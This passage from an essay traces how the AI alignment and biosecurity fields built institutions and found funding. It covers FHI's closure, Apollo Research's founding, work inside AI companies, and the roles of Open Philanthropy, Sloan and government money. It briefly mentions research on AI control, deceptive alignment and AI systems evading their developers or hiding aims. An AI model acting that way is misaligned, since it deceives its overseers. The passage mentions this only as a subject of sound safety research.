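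The Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, gave AI alignment a base at a respected university, although in a philosophy faculty. In 2016 Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. His students could work on alignment while earning ordinary computer science doctorates, so they could still get other jobs in AI if alignment research came to nothing.

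By then companies were hiring too. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, offered more computing power and better pay than universities, and in the early years they also gave researchers considerable freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that researchers there could still do work with no obvious commercial use. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became another large employer.

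A second group of non-profits followed, partly because some researchers wanted to do similar experiments without working for a company. Redwood Research started in 2021. It planned to grow quickly but later shrank, and it now works mainly on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade their developers. METR, which tests what leading AI models can do, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. The founders of both organizations had worked at leading AI companies, so those companies had trained some of the people who later examined their products.

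The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It could hire technical staff to test AI models and, unlike a charity, report directly to ministers.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives rough staff numbers for most of these institutions, guessed from team pages, LinkedIn and published research.

| Institution | Form | Estimated staff in 2025 (FTEs) | Latest known position |
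|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Non-profit | 5, in advocacy | Put communications and policy ahead of technical research in 2024 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | University centre | None | Closed in April 2024 |
| CHAI | University centre | 10 | Listed as active in 2025 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 10 | Works mainly on AI control |
| METR | Non-profit | 31 | Still testing leading models in 2026 |
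| Apollo Research | Non-profit until 2026, now a company | 19 | Expanding in the United States |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | 50 technical, 25 in governance | Still testing leading models in 2026 |

Newer kinds of employer, such as companies, seem to have joined universities in alignment research without replacing them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that university groups have about 130 technical staff in total, and that the teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have only 90. The company total is probably too low, though. A reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, against the 30 listed, and the author agreed that the companies might have more staff than estimated.

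### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who was giving Oxford a much larger sum. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), and calls it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear home discipline, and FHI had none of these. Sandberg warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

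At first Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. They studied the ethics of human enhancement for a project funded by the European Union, and spent what time they could on the questions they cared about more. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks that brought together people who had been working separately, including Yudkowsky.

AI became a main subject at FHI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's researchers began publishing at ordinary AI conferences. Under Frickel and Gross's theory, a movement that wants to win over an established discipline should do this.

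Bostrom tried to protect his staff from the usual demands of academic life. They didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. But although they worked at Oxford, most had little job security. FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. Sandberg defends the short contracts, arguing that they let FHI take a chance on unusual people when the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

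After *Superintelligence*, FHI grew to about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. It set up a biosafety team and attended a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva in 2017. That year Allan Dafoe joined to start an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team. FHI also supplied people to new institutions. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dafoe's programme left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

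By then FHI was in serious trouble with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. In 2018 FHI had received a £13.3 million grant, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process new appointments and, from 2020, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use one small grant that the university had already approved, and they named that amount of work "the Oxford".

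Some of the lost work was in biosecurity. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that at one point reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to produce longer-range forecasts for the whole world, and a donor offered to pay, but the expansion didn't happen. According to the journalist Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers.

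The faculty had complaints of its own. FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff used the wrong email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty to pay for a guest's phone card. These were small matters, but Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

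FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes.

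In January 2023 Bostrom published one of his own emails from 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he had used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August its representative told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. He returned to work, but by then FHI had spent months without its director. Senior staff discussed bringing in a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university altogether, but none of this happened. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

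Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked FHI for an important contribution. Neither statement mentions a dispute. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He also said the 1996 email had nothing to do with the closure.

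Most of the evidence about the closure comes from FHI's side. Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed thought the faculty had designed the freezes to stifle the institute, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. FHI's admissions of its own mistakes are easier to trust. Sandberg writes that it did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would receive its messages, and kept its early informal structure for too long. The Global Priorities Institute, which asked similarly broad questions but did more conventional academic work, was still operating in the same faculty when Ough wrote. Its survival suggests that Oxford's rules were not the whole problem, although a smaller and more conventional centre would also have run into them less often.

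The history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is a reason for field-builders to create several employers early. In its closing statement, FHI said that AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and universities now study questions that once barely survived in one philosophy department. Its researchers could therefore move to other employers in 2024, but several of them might have had to change subject if Oxford had closed FHI in 2008.

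### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 a grant let him do some safety research on the side. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports him saying that the grant removed his excuses, because he no longer had to worry so much about money or a stable career.

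In early 2023 he paused the doctorate and joined MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. He came to think that the greatest danger was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. He also thought nobody was building tests for it. MATS gave him time to develop a research plan, try experiments and find colleagues. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start an organisation.

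Apollo Research announced its launch in London in May 2023 with a team of eight. It planned to test how models behaved and study their internal workings, because a sufficiently capable model might learn to pass any test of its behaviour. It had enough money to start but was $1.4 million short for its first year. Rethink Priorities, an established research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, and Open Philanthropy gave Apollo about $1.5 million the following month.

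Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He can say how he met his colleagues, but he can't know what he would have done without the programme. The grantmaker who published his remark also says that the stories are partly cherry-picked. Hubinger's support helps explain why Apollo started so quickly. In his comments on Manifund's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a funding appeal for Apollo, he wrote that its agenda was close to the one he would have designed for a new organisation. He also wrote that he trusted Hobbhahn because he had mentored him, and a researcher applying from outside would have had neither advantage.

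It is harder to say what the field would have lacked without Apollo Research. METR's predecessor was already testing models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo described its work as narrower and deeper. Apollo also said that a second, fairly independent team would be worth having even if both did the same things. This seems right for safety testing, where one team may miss what another finds, but such overlap makes either team's added value hard to measure.

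Apollo expected to leave its sponsor after six to twelve months, but it took more than two and a half years. It left as a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. When Apollo Research (2026) announced the change in January 2026, it had found growing demand for its research and tests and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand. It raised money from investors to build products, while philanthropists continued to support its governance work and some of its research.

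In 2023 Apollo wrote that it was wary of the incentives of selling safety services and would ideally rely on charitable or public money. Now it hopes to sell tools to some of the kinds of company whose models it tests. To guard against this conflict of interest, it reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was given that seat. If the board grows to six, a second seat will have the same role. One director in three can raise concerns but can't win a vote alone, so the protection depends on what other powers the independent directors have.

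Apollo has continued to grow. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new three-person office in San Francisco, plans for another in Washington, and a product called Watcher that monitors AI systems while they write code. Apollo's main research had moved from testing current models to studying whether future ones will develop hidden aims. In September 2026 Hobbhahn testified before the US Senate. Less than four years earlier he was still a doctoral student, which suggests how quickly a small field can turn a newcomer into a recognised expert. It also shows how much such a field relies on the judgement of the few people who back newcomers.

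### Biosecurity after the anthrax letters

Biosecurity's institutions found a large customer much sooner. When D. A. Henderson, Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby started the Johns Hopkins centre in 1998, they had to persuade officials that a biological attack on civilians was worth planning for. In June 2001, a few months before the anthrax letters of that autumn, the centre helped to run an exercise called *Dark Winter*. Former senior officials responded to a fictional smallpox attack, with Sam Nunn, a former senator, playing the president.

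The US government soon raised its spending on civilian biodefence from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had almost no other market. Officials needed advice on how to spend this money, and the Hopkins group was one of the few civilian bodies that had already studied the problem. Government agencies and their contractors also created jobs, so a university could offer a degree in biodefence and reasonably expect its graduates to find work. George Mason University, close to Washington, started graduate programmes in the subject, including a doctorate. Alignment had no comparable set of employers until about 20 years later.

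Government demand also influenced what the field studied. In 2005 more than 700 American microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the National Institutes of Health was favouring a few likely weapons agents over microbes that mattered more to public health. The expansion also gave more people access to dangerous organisms. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He had died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that did most to expand biodefence, and field-builders in biosecurity can't assume that each additional laboratory makes people safer.

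The Hopkins team also dealt with its hosts more successfully than FHI did. In 2003 O'Toole, Inglesby and many of their colleagues left for a new centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, but kept their offices in Baltimore. In 2017 they returned to Johns Hopkins, where they are now the Center for Health Security. They remained a recognisable group through both moves, perhaps because they worked on public health and so fitted more easily into a medical centre or a school of public health. FHI had considered moving to physics, though hardly any of its research belonged there.

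Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001 as an independent non-profit, mainly to reduce nuclear risks. Its biological programme could draw on its founders' contacts and reputation. It helped health officials from Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian territories share information about outbreaks. In 2019, with the Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit, it published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries on their preparedness. The United States came first, but within two years it had one of the largest recorded death tolls from Covid-19. The index measured capacities, which governments may fail to use, but the result is still a warning that a respected name can make a measurement seem more reliable than it is.

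In 2024 the Initiative also incubated a separate organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which grew out of its work on the sale of synthetic DNA and helps suppliers check whether customers are ordering dangerous sequences. A charity started from scratch might have taken years to gain the trust of the governments and companies it needed.

Covid-19 led to more institutions. Jennifer Nuzzo left the Hopkins centre to direct the Pandemic Center that Brown University opened in 2022. New technical non-profits also appeared, and SecureBio most resembles those in alignment. Its staff sequence the genetic material in sewage to look for unfamiliar pathogens. They also test AI models on practical virology, work that now belongs to both fields. SecureBio's co-founder Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and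 his laboratory gave it a scientific base that MIRI lacked in 2000. Because SecureBio is independent, it can hire engineers without asking a faculty to treat them as academics.

### Working inside an AI company

Alignment researchers disagree most about working for AI companies, the employers that give them the best access. The case for joining one is that its staff can study models before release and may be able to change how the company trains them. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Ough writes that every major language model now relies on it. An outsider could have published the idea, but company staff still had to build it into the products.

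Companies can also be better places to learn. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, did internships at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI before taking a job at Anthropic. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says that his theoretical work at FHI was fairly useless, while the DeepMind internship showed him that alignment was a realistic career. At Anthropic he found an excellent mentor and research that suited him. This is a single case, and all three internships took place during the pandemic. He said the CHAI internship suffered because it was remote and eight time zones away.

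Critics answer that a company decides which of its researchers' findings anyone else will see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications as part of a large review process, and that researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects altogether. Another former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, and the article includes no reply from the company, so their accounts may not be typical. But if researchers do avoid projects for this reason, the problem is serious even if reviewers rarely block a paper, because nobody outside the company can count the projects that were never started.

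A researcher inside a company can reply that people outside are dependent too. Non-profits rely on a small circle of donors, and they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. They may hesitate to publish something that would lead the developer to withdraw that access. Company experience can also help people after they leave, as it helped the founders of METR and the Alignment Research Center. On this view, a few years at a company train researchers for work that eventually benefits the public.

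The critics' best counterexample is OpenAI, which in July 2023 created a team, co-led by Leike, to work on aligning systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently did not conclude that alignment researchers should avoid AI companies altogether. This suggests that access inside a company is valuable but lasts only as long as its managers allow it, so it seems reasonable for researchers to ask who could take it away before they accept a job.

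The disagreement is about how often safety staff change what a company does. Outsiders can read the papers those staff publish, but they see few of the internal arguments and can't easily tell whether the company would have acted differently without the staff. The influence of biosecurity researchers in secret government laboratories is similarly hard to judge, although the limits on publication there are meant to protect the public from dangerous information.

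In October 2026 Apollo Research proposed a middle course, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with lasting, deep access, to check what the companies say about their models. They would see much of what a company's employees see, but someone other than the company would pay their salaries. The company could still ask them to leave unless a contract or a law prevented it.

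## Who paid, and how money steers a field

Evaluators who work inside an AI company but aren't paid by it need another funder. For most of alignment's history, that funder has been a foundation backed by one or two rich donors. Biosecurity has relied on foundations too, but governments have spent far more on it. Funders set a field's size and influence which questions people study, who can afford to join, and who loses a job when a project fails.

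### What a funder can offer

| Form of payment | Good for | Who bears the risk | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core support: money an organisation can spend as it likes | Building an institution | Mostly the funder | Keeping the funder's trust |
| Project grant: money for a stated piece of work | Questions that both sides can define in advance | Shared, though staff may lose their jobs at the end | Clear plans and cautious promises |
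| Request for proposals: a public call on a chosen topic | Finding people the funder does not know | Applicants, who write proposals unpaid | Describing one's work in the funder's terms |
| Career-transition grant: living costs while someone retrains | People who could not otherwise afford to switch | Mostly the recipient | Willingness to leave a secure path |
| Prize: payment for a result | Problems where a good answer is easy to recognise | Entrants, who earn nothing unless they win | Quick work by people with time to spare |
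| Conference or workshop | Introducing people who might work together | The funder, for a fairly small sum | Being available and getting on with people |

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop* lists a $198,000 workshop for congressional staff. It also lists an offer to SecureBio of $4 million over three years in core support, which SecureBio could move between salaries, equipment and rent as needed. But an organisation funded this way depends on one funder's continuing confidence.

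Prizes pass the most risk to researchers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for ways to get an AI system to report the information it has, even when a false answer would look better to its users. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in total for 56 of them, so the other 141 earned nothing. Prizes also show newcomers what kind of work people in the field admire.

A request for proposals can reach people a funder's staff have never met. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy called for technical AI safety proposals and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Myers's work on NIH grants suggests that most applicants to such a call will already be doing work similar to what the funder wants.

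The grant that let Marius Hobbhahn try safety research in 2022 came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and often supports individuals. Someone who leaves a job for such a grant takes a risk, because the money may run out before it is clear whether the change has worked. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by the Coefficient Giving grantmaker Asya Bergal, suggested insurance for people who leave other jobs to start field-building projects. If the project failed and they could not find a decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. That could cost up to $300,000 a person, but the reader expected most of them to find work within a few months.

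### The Sloan Foundation's ten years

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, began paying for biosecurity work in 2000, a year before the anthrax letters. By its own account, it had spent $44.1 million on the subject when it stopped in 2010. Paula Olsiewski, a Sloan programme director, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that the foundation studied the field, chose a few people and organisations, and invited them to apply.

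Its money supported the former Hopkins group during its years in Pittsburgh and the National Academies committee that in 2004 proposed reviewing dangerous experiments. It also paid for police training through Interpol, research on filtering the air in large buildings, and work to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by post. Olsiewski said the work on DNA orders was part of the reason the US government issued guidance on DNA sales.

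The Sloan Foundation also claims that the programme drew so much attention to biological threats that US biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010. The anthrax letters more likely caused most of that rise. The foundation's work may have affected how officials spent the money, since it had paid for some of the advice they received, but that effect is harder to measure. Much of the praise for the programme also comes from people with a stake in it. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who wrote a book about it, worked at the Pittsburgh centre that Sloan supported.

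Sloan usually funds a subject for about ten years and then moves on. This stops grantees from assuming the money will last for ever and gives them time to look for more. Many of its biosecurity grantees were still working on the subject in 2013, but by then the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field, so there were few funders to replace Sloan.

### Government money

In January 2002 President Bush signed a bill that provided $2.9 billion for defence against bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a brief surge that followed at state and local level, when many of the roughly 2,000 laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and prepared to work around the clock. By 2014 the federal government had invested about $79 billion in civilian biodefence (*The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, 2014), about 1,800 times what Sloan spent.

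Nobody in government keeps a proper account of this money. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that programmes in at least ten departments and agencies would receive $12.9 billion that year. About 13% ($1.7 billion) was for biosecurity programmes against bioterrorism, and much of the rest was for general preparedness. The total was almost $800 million lower than the year before.

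Olsiewski attributed such declines to politics. After an attack the public wants protection, but when several years pass without one, nobody presses politicians to keep paying. Priorities can also change with the government. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, although such vaccines had been among the first available against Covid-19. A laboratory that depends on federal contracts may therefore have no steadier a funder than an alignment charity does, even though the government is much richer.

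Most of these billions went to things that governments buy or run, such as vaccines, stockpiles and laboratories, leaving little for independent experts who might tell a government it was preparing for the wrong threat.

### Open Philanthropy and the unlikely catastrophe

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Olsiewski for the research that led to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. One of the interviewers, Alexander Berger, now runs Coefficient Giving. The programme began about five years before Covid-19, with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

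In a 2017 talk on Open Philanthropy's thinking, Claire Zabel, who worked there, said that biosecurity had long lacked funding, that many people had left the field, and that young people found it very hard to enter. Unlike most of the field, Open Philanthropy focused on global catastrophic biological risks, by which it meant events that could threaten civilisation and might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Zabel said that until recently it had been almost taboo to discuss attacks with more than a million deaths. She partly blamed the shortage of funding, since researchers had to seem relevant and small outbreaks are more common.

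Open Philanthropy wanted to change the field's emphasis as well as add researchers. Zabel said it hoped many researchers in the field would care about the same risks it did, and that it was keen to support people who showed signs of moving that way. In 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins centre. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* called this one of the larger biosecurity grants of recent years. It was only about 1% of what the federal government was spending each year on defence against bioterrorism, but independent policy research had so little money that a grant of this size could change what the experts worked on.

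Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, thought that was a problem. She had already objected when Bill Gates began to warn about bioterrorism. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos 2017), she wrote that interest in bioterrorism comes in bursts, usually after an incident such as the anthrax letters. She doubted that terrorists had the ability or the motive to use very powerful biological weapons, and worried that talking about bioterrorism distracted people from what states might do.

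In 2019 she criticized Open Philanthropy in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She wrote that global catastrophes are among the least likely risks that biosecurity covers, yet Open Philanthropy's money was drawing much of the field's experienced staff towards them. She feared that this could permanently narrow what researchers thought about and what governments did. She also objected to a private foundation becoming so influential in international policy before outsiders had studied its effects.

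Defenders of this kind of funding reply that experts who rely on precedent suffer from failures of imagination. Gregory Lewis, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, gives the biological reasons in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Evolution favours pathogens that reproduce, not those that kill as many people as possible. A person could design a pathogen to do the latter, so natural plagues may be a poor guide to what a laboratory could produce.

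That argument shows that the past may be a poor guide, but not how large the danger is. Lewis cites a 2008 survey whose median respondent gave a 10% chance that a single engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100. He advises readers not to give that estimate much weight. The respondents were attending the Future of Humanity Institute's own conference on global catastrophic risks, and were presumably more worried than most experts.

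Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argue that biosecurity is worth paying for even if the probability of extinction is tiny. One of their models puts the chance of human extinction through bioterrorism at 0.014% a century. They consider a $250 billion programme that reduces such risks by 1%, which here means by 1.4 in a million. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, they have 320 billion years of life between them, and a 1.4-in-a-million chance of saving those years is worth about 450,000 of them. The programme would then cost about $560,000 for each year saved, far more than health services normally pay. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead put the likely cost at between ten cents and some tens of dollars for each year saved, because they also count everyone who could live in the future.

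So Lentzos and Open Philanthropy could agree on the probability and still disagree about how to spend the money. Someone who gives little weight to people who may never be born has good reason to side with Lentzos. Snyder-Beattie is now the managing director of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, so his side of the argument has the larger budget.

The study of mirror life shows how far a funder can steer research. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, and an immune system might fail to recognise them. Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into the danger. In 2019 the organisation began to fund Kevin Esvelt at MIT, who read up on mirror life as part of his work. In December 2024 Esvelt and 37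 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells.

This is the best example for Open Philanthropy's defenders, because researchers who waited for precedents would have had no reason to look for the danger. It also supports Lentzos's point about influence, since a suggestion inside one foundation led to an international debate about a danger that may prove to be small.

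In practice the two sides want many of the same things. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists work on cheap masks for essential workers, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens. All of these would help in an ordinary pandemic. Zabel expected more conflict over drugs and vaccines that are developed against one engineered threat and might never have another use.

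### How alignment found its money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from technology, invited AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, where they met people who feared advanced AI. Many attendees signed a letter calling for research on making AI systems safe and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. It received about 300 proposals, and in July it announced grants totaling about $7 million to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy had added about $1.2 million so that the institute could fund more applicants.

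The largest grant, of $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI strategy run by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. The other 36 averaged about $150,000, which could pay for part of a doctorate but not a laboratory. How the grants were awarded probably mattered more than their size. Computer scientists at well-known universities had competed for them and expert reviewers had judged the proposals, so a student could tell a supervisor that grants were available in the subject. Several winners would have done similar work anyway, and nobody knows how many did the work only because of the grants.

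Open Philanthropy soon became the dominant funder. In 2016 it gave $5.6 million to help start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders joined OpenAI's board. That grant was more than four times the size of the Future of Life Institute's whole round. It is also the grant most open to criticism, because it helped build what became one of the largest AI companies, and the influence Open Philanthropy hoped for is hard to trace.

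In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a rival funder, the Future Fund, to support work on AI, biosecurity and other long-term dangers. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and it had committed about $130 million by the end of June. It gave some people money to grant to others, which made it easier for newcomers to get funding without knowing the fund's staff.

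In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, but much of it was gone. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees never received what the fund had promised, including people who had already made plans around the money. Others had been paid and didn't know whether FTX's creditors could demand the money back. The Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. A court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

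Open Philanthropy offered to consider grantees who had lost their funding, but paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out what it could afford. The two largest funders had failed or hesitated within weeks of each other, and the fields survived because one of them still had billions of dollars. Before November, someone choosing between grants would have had little reason to ask whether the donor's company was honest, and few organisations would have refused the money on suspicion alone.

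### Who pays for alignment now

Coefficient Giving remains the largest philanthropic funder whose spending outsiders can follow. Bergal reports that its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That is over twenty times the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. The team covers global catastrophic risks but now works mostly on AI. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million since it began about a decade ago.

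The capacity-building team's biggest grantees include the MATS fellowship, the Constellation and London offices, the career advice group 80,000 Hours, and Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI and publishes Transformer. So someone can hear about alignment from a student group, read about it in Transformer, train at MATS and rent a desk at Constellation, while the same foundation funds all four.

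Other philanthropists give less. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The British government put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research outside the institute, with Anthropic among the fund's partners.

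AI companies may spend as much on alignment as any foundation, but they spend it mainly on salaries and computing power and do not publish a comparable figure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 90 technical safety staff at these companies. If each costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total is $90 million before computing costs. Companies also make grants, such as the $10 million OpenAI offered for outside research in 2023, some of which came from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

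Much larger sums may follow. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation held shares worth about $130 billion and promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. Only part of this is likely to reach either field. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars.

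### What changes when one funder dominates

A young field can benefit from one large funder. Training programmes are of little use without jobs for their graduates, and new employers need graduates to hire, so it helps if one funder can pay for both at once. In 2016, a foundation convinced that alignment mattered could also act before an academic discipline agreed, and it could promise money for long enough to make changing careers sensible.

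It can also leave whole areas without support. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which in 2024 withdrew from several subjects that Open Philanthropy had supported. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum discussion started by Muehlhauser, by then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, readers asked whether Good Ventures would pay for right-of-centre policy work. One commenter did not object to donors following their values, but argued that a funder so important to a field should say openly what it will not support, because otherwise people can waste months on proposals that never had a chance and other donors will not know there is a gap to fill.

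A field with more funders misses fewer good projects, as a reader of the forum survey *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* pointed out. If four funders judge independently and each mistakenly rejects half of all good projects, together they miss only $0.5^4$, or about 6%. But more funders also let through more bad projects. If each has a 10% chance of approving a particular harmful project, the chance that at least one of the four approves it is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

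This second figure matters more in biosecurity, because a single badly chosen experiment could do lasting damage. Variety is more valuable in alignment while nobody knows which research will work. Both calculations assume that the funders think independently, but four donors who read the same advisers may make the same choices.

It is harder to tell whether dependence on one funder silences critics, since people who keep quiet leave no record. An AI and biosecurity researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* complained that Washington had begun to treat existential risk from AI as a given, and asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. This is only one person, whose fear may have been mistaken. But Lentzos criticised Open Philanthropy under her own name, and Transformer published an article on the insularity of AI safety while relying on funding from Coefficient Giving. Senior people and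 established publications can risk offending a funder more easily than a researcher whose contract ends next year can.

### Is money or people the limit?

When Zabel spoke in 2017, biosecurity seemed to need money first, because trained people were leaving for lack of it. Bergal describes nearly the opposite situation in AI safety in 2026. Constellation was looking for a chief executive, projects needed founders, and she thought many people in line for research and policy jobs would do more good running programmes. A colleague she quotes said that many projects could have much more impact with a couple of great hires.

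A funder like Bergal is likely to see things this way because she has money and is looking for people to give it to, while a rejected applicant has time to work and is looking for money. Both can be right about different jobs. If a field has plenty of capable beginners but hardly anyone who can manage them, a larger budget will mostly raise the few managers' pay. If people were short at every level, funders would have money left over even after lowering their standards. An institution with both money and candidates may still be unable to hire, as the Future of Humanity Institute was during its faculty's freeze.

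The third shortage is of people who can decide where the money should go. The capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for AI grantmaking, and averaged about $14 million in grants per person in 2025. If AI company employees gave away another $1 billion a year at the same rate, they would need more than 70 grantmakers, about twice as many as Coefficient Giving has for AI now. Giving larger grants to existing organisations would take less work, but it would do little for anyone the current funders have overlooked.

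Employees who became donors would at least reduce the field's dependence on one foundation. They know the technology, and some could support work that Good Ventures avoids. But the money would still come from a single industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several of the field's largest budgets at once. Some of these donors would also be funding groups that test their own employer's models or argue for laws that would make their shares worth less, though a few may welcome that. A charity that wants to publish an unwelcome result about a donor's company will be safer if it also has money from other sources.

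## Finding and selecting talented people

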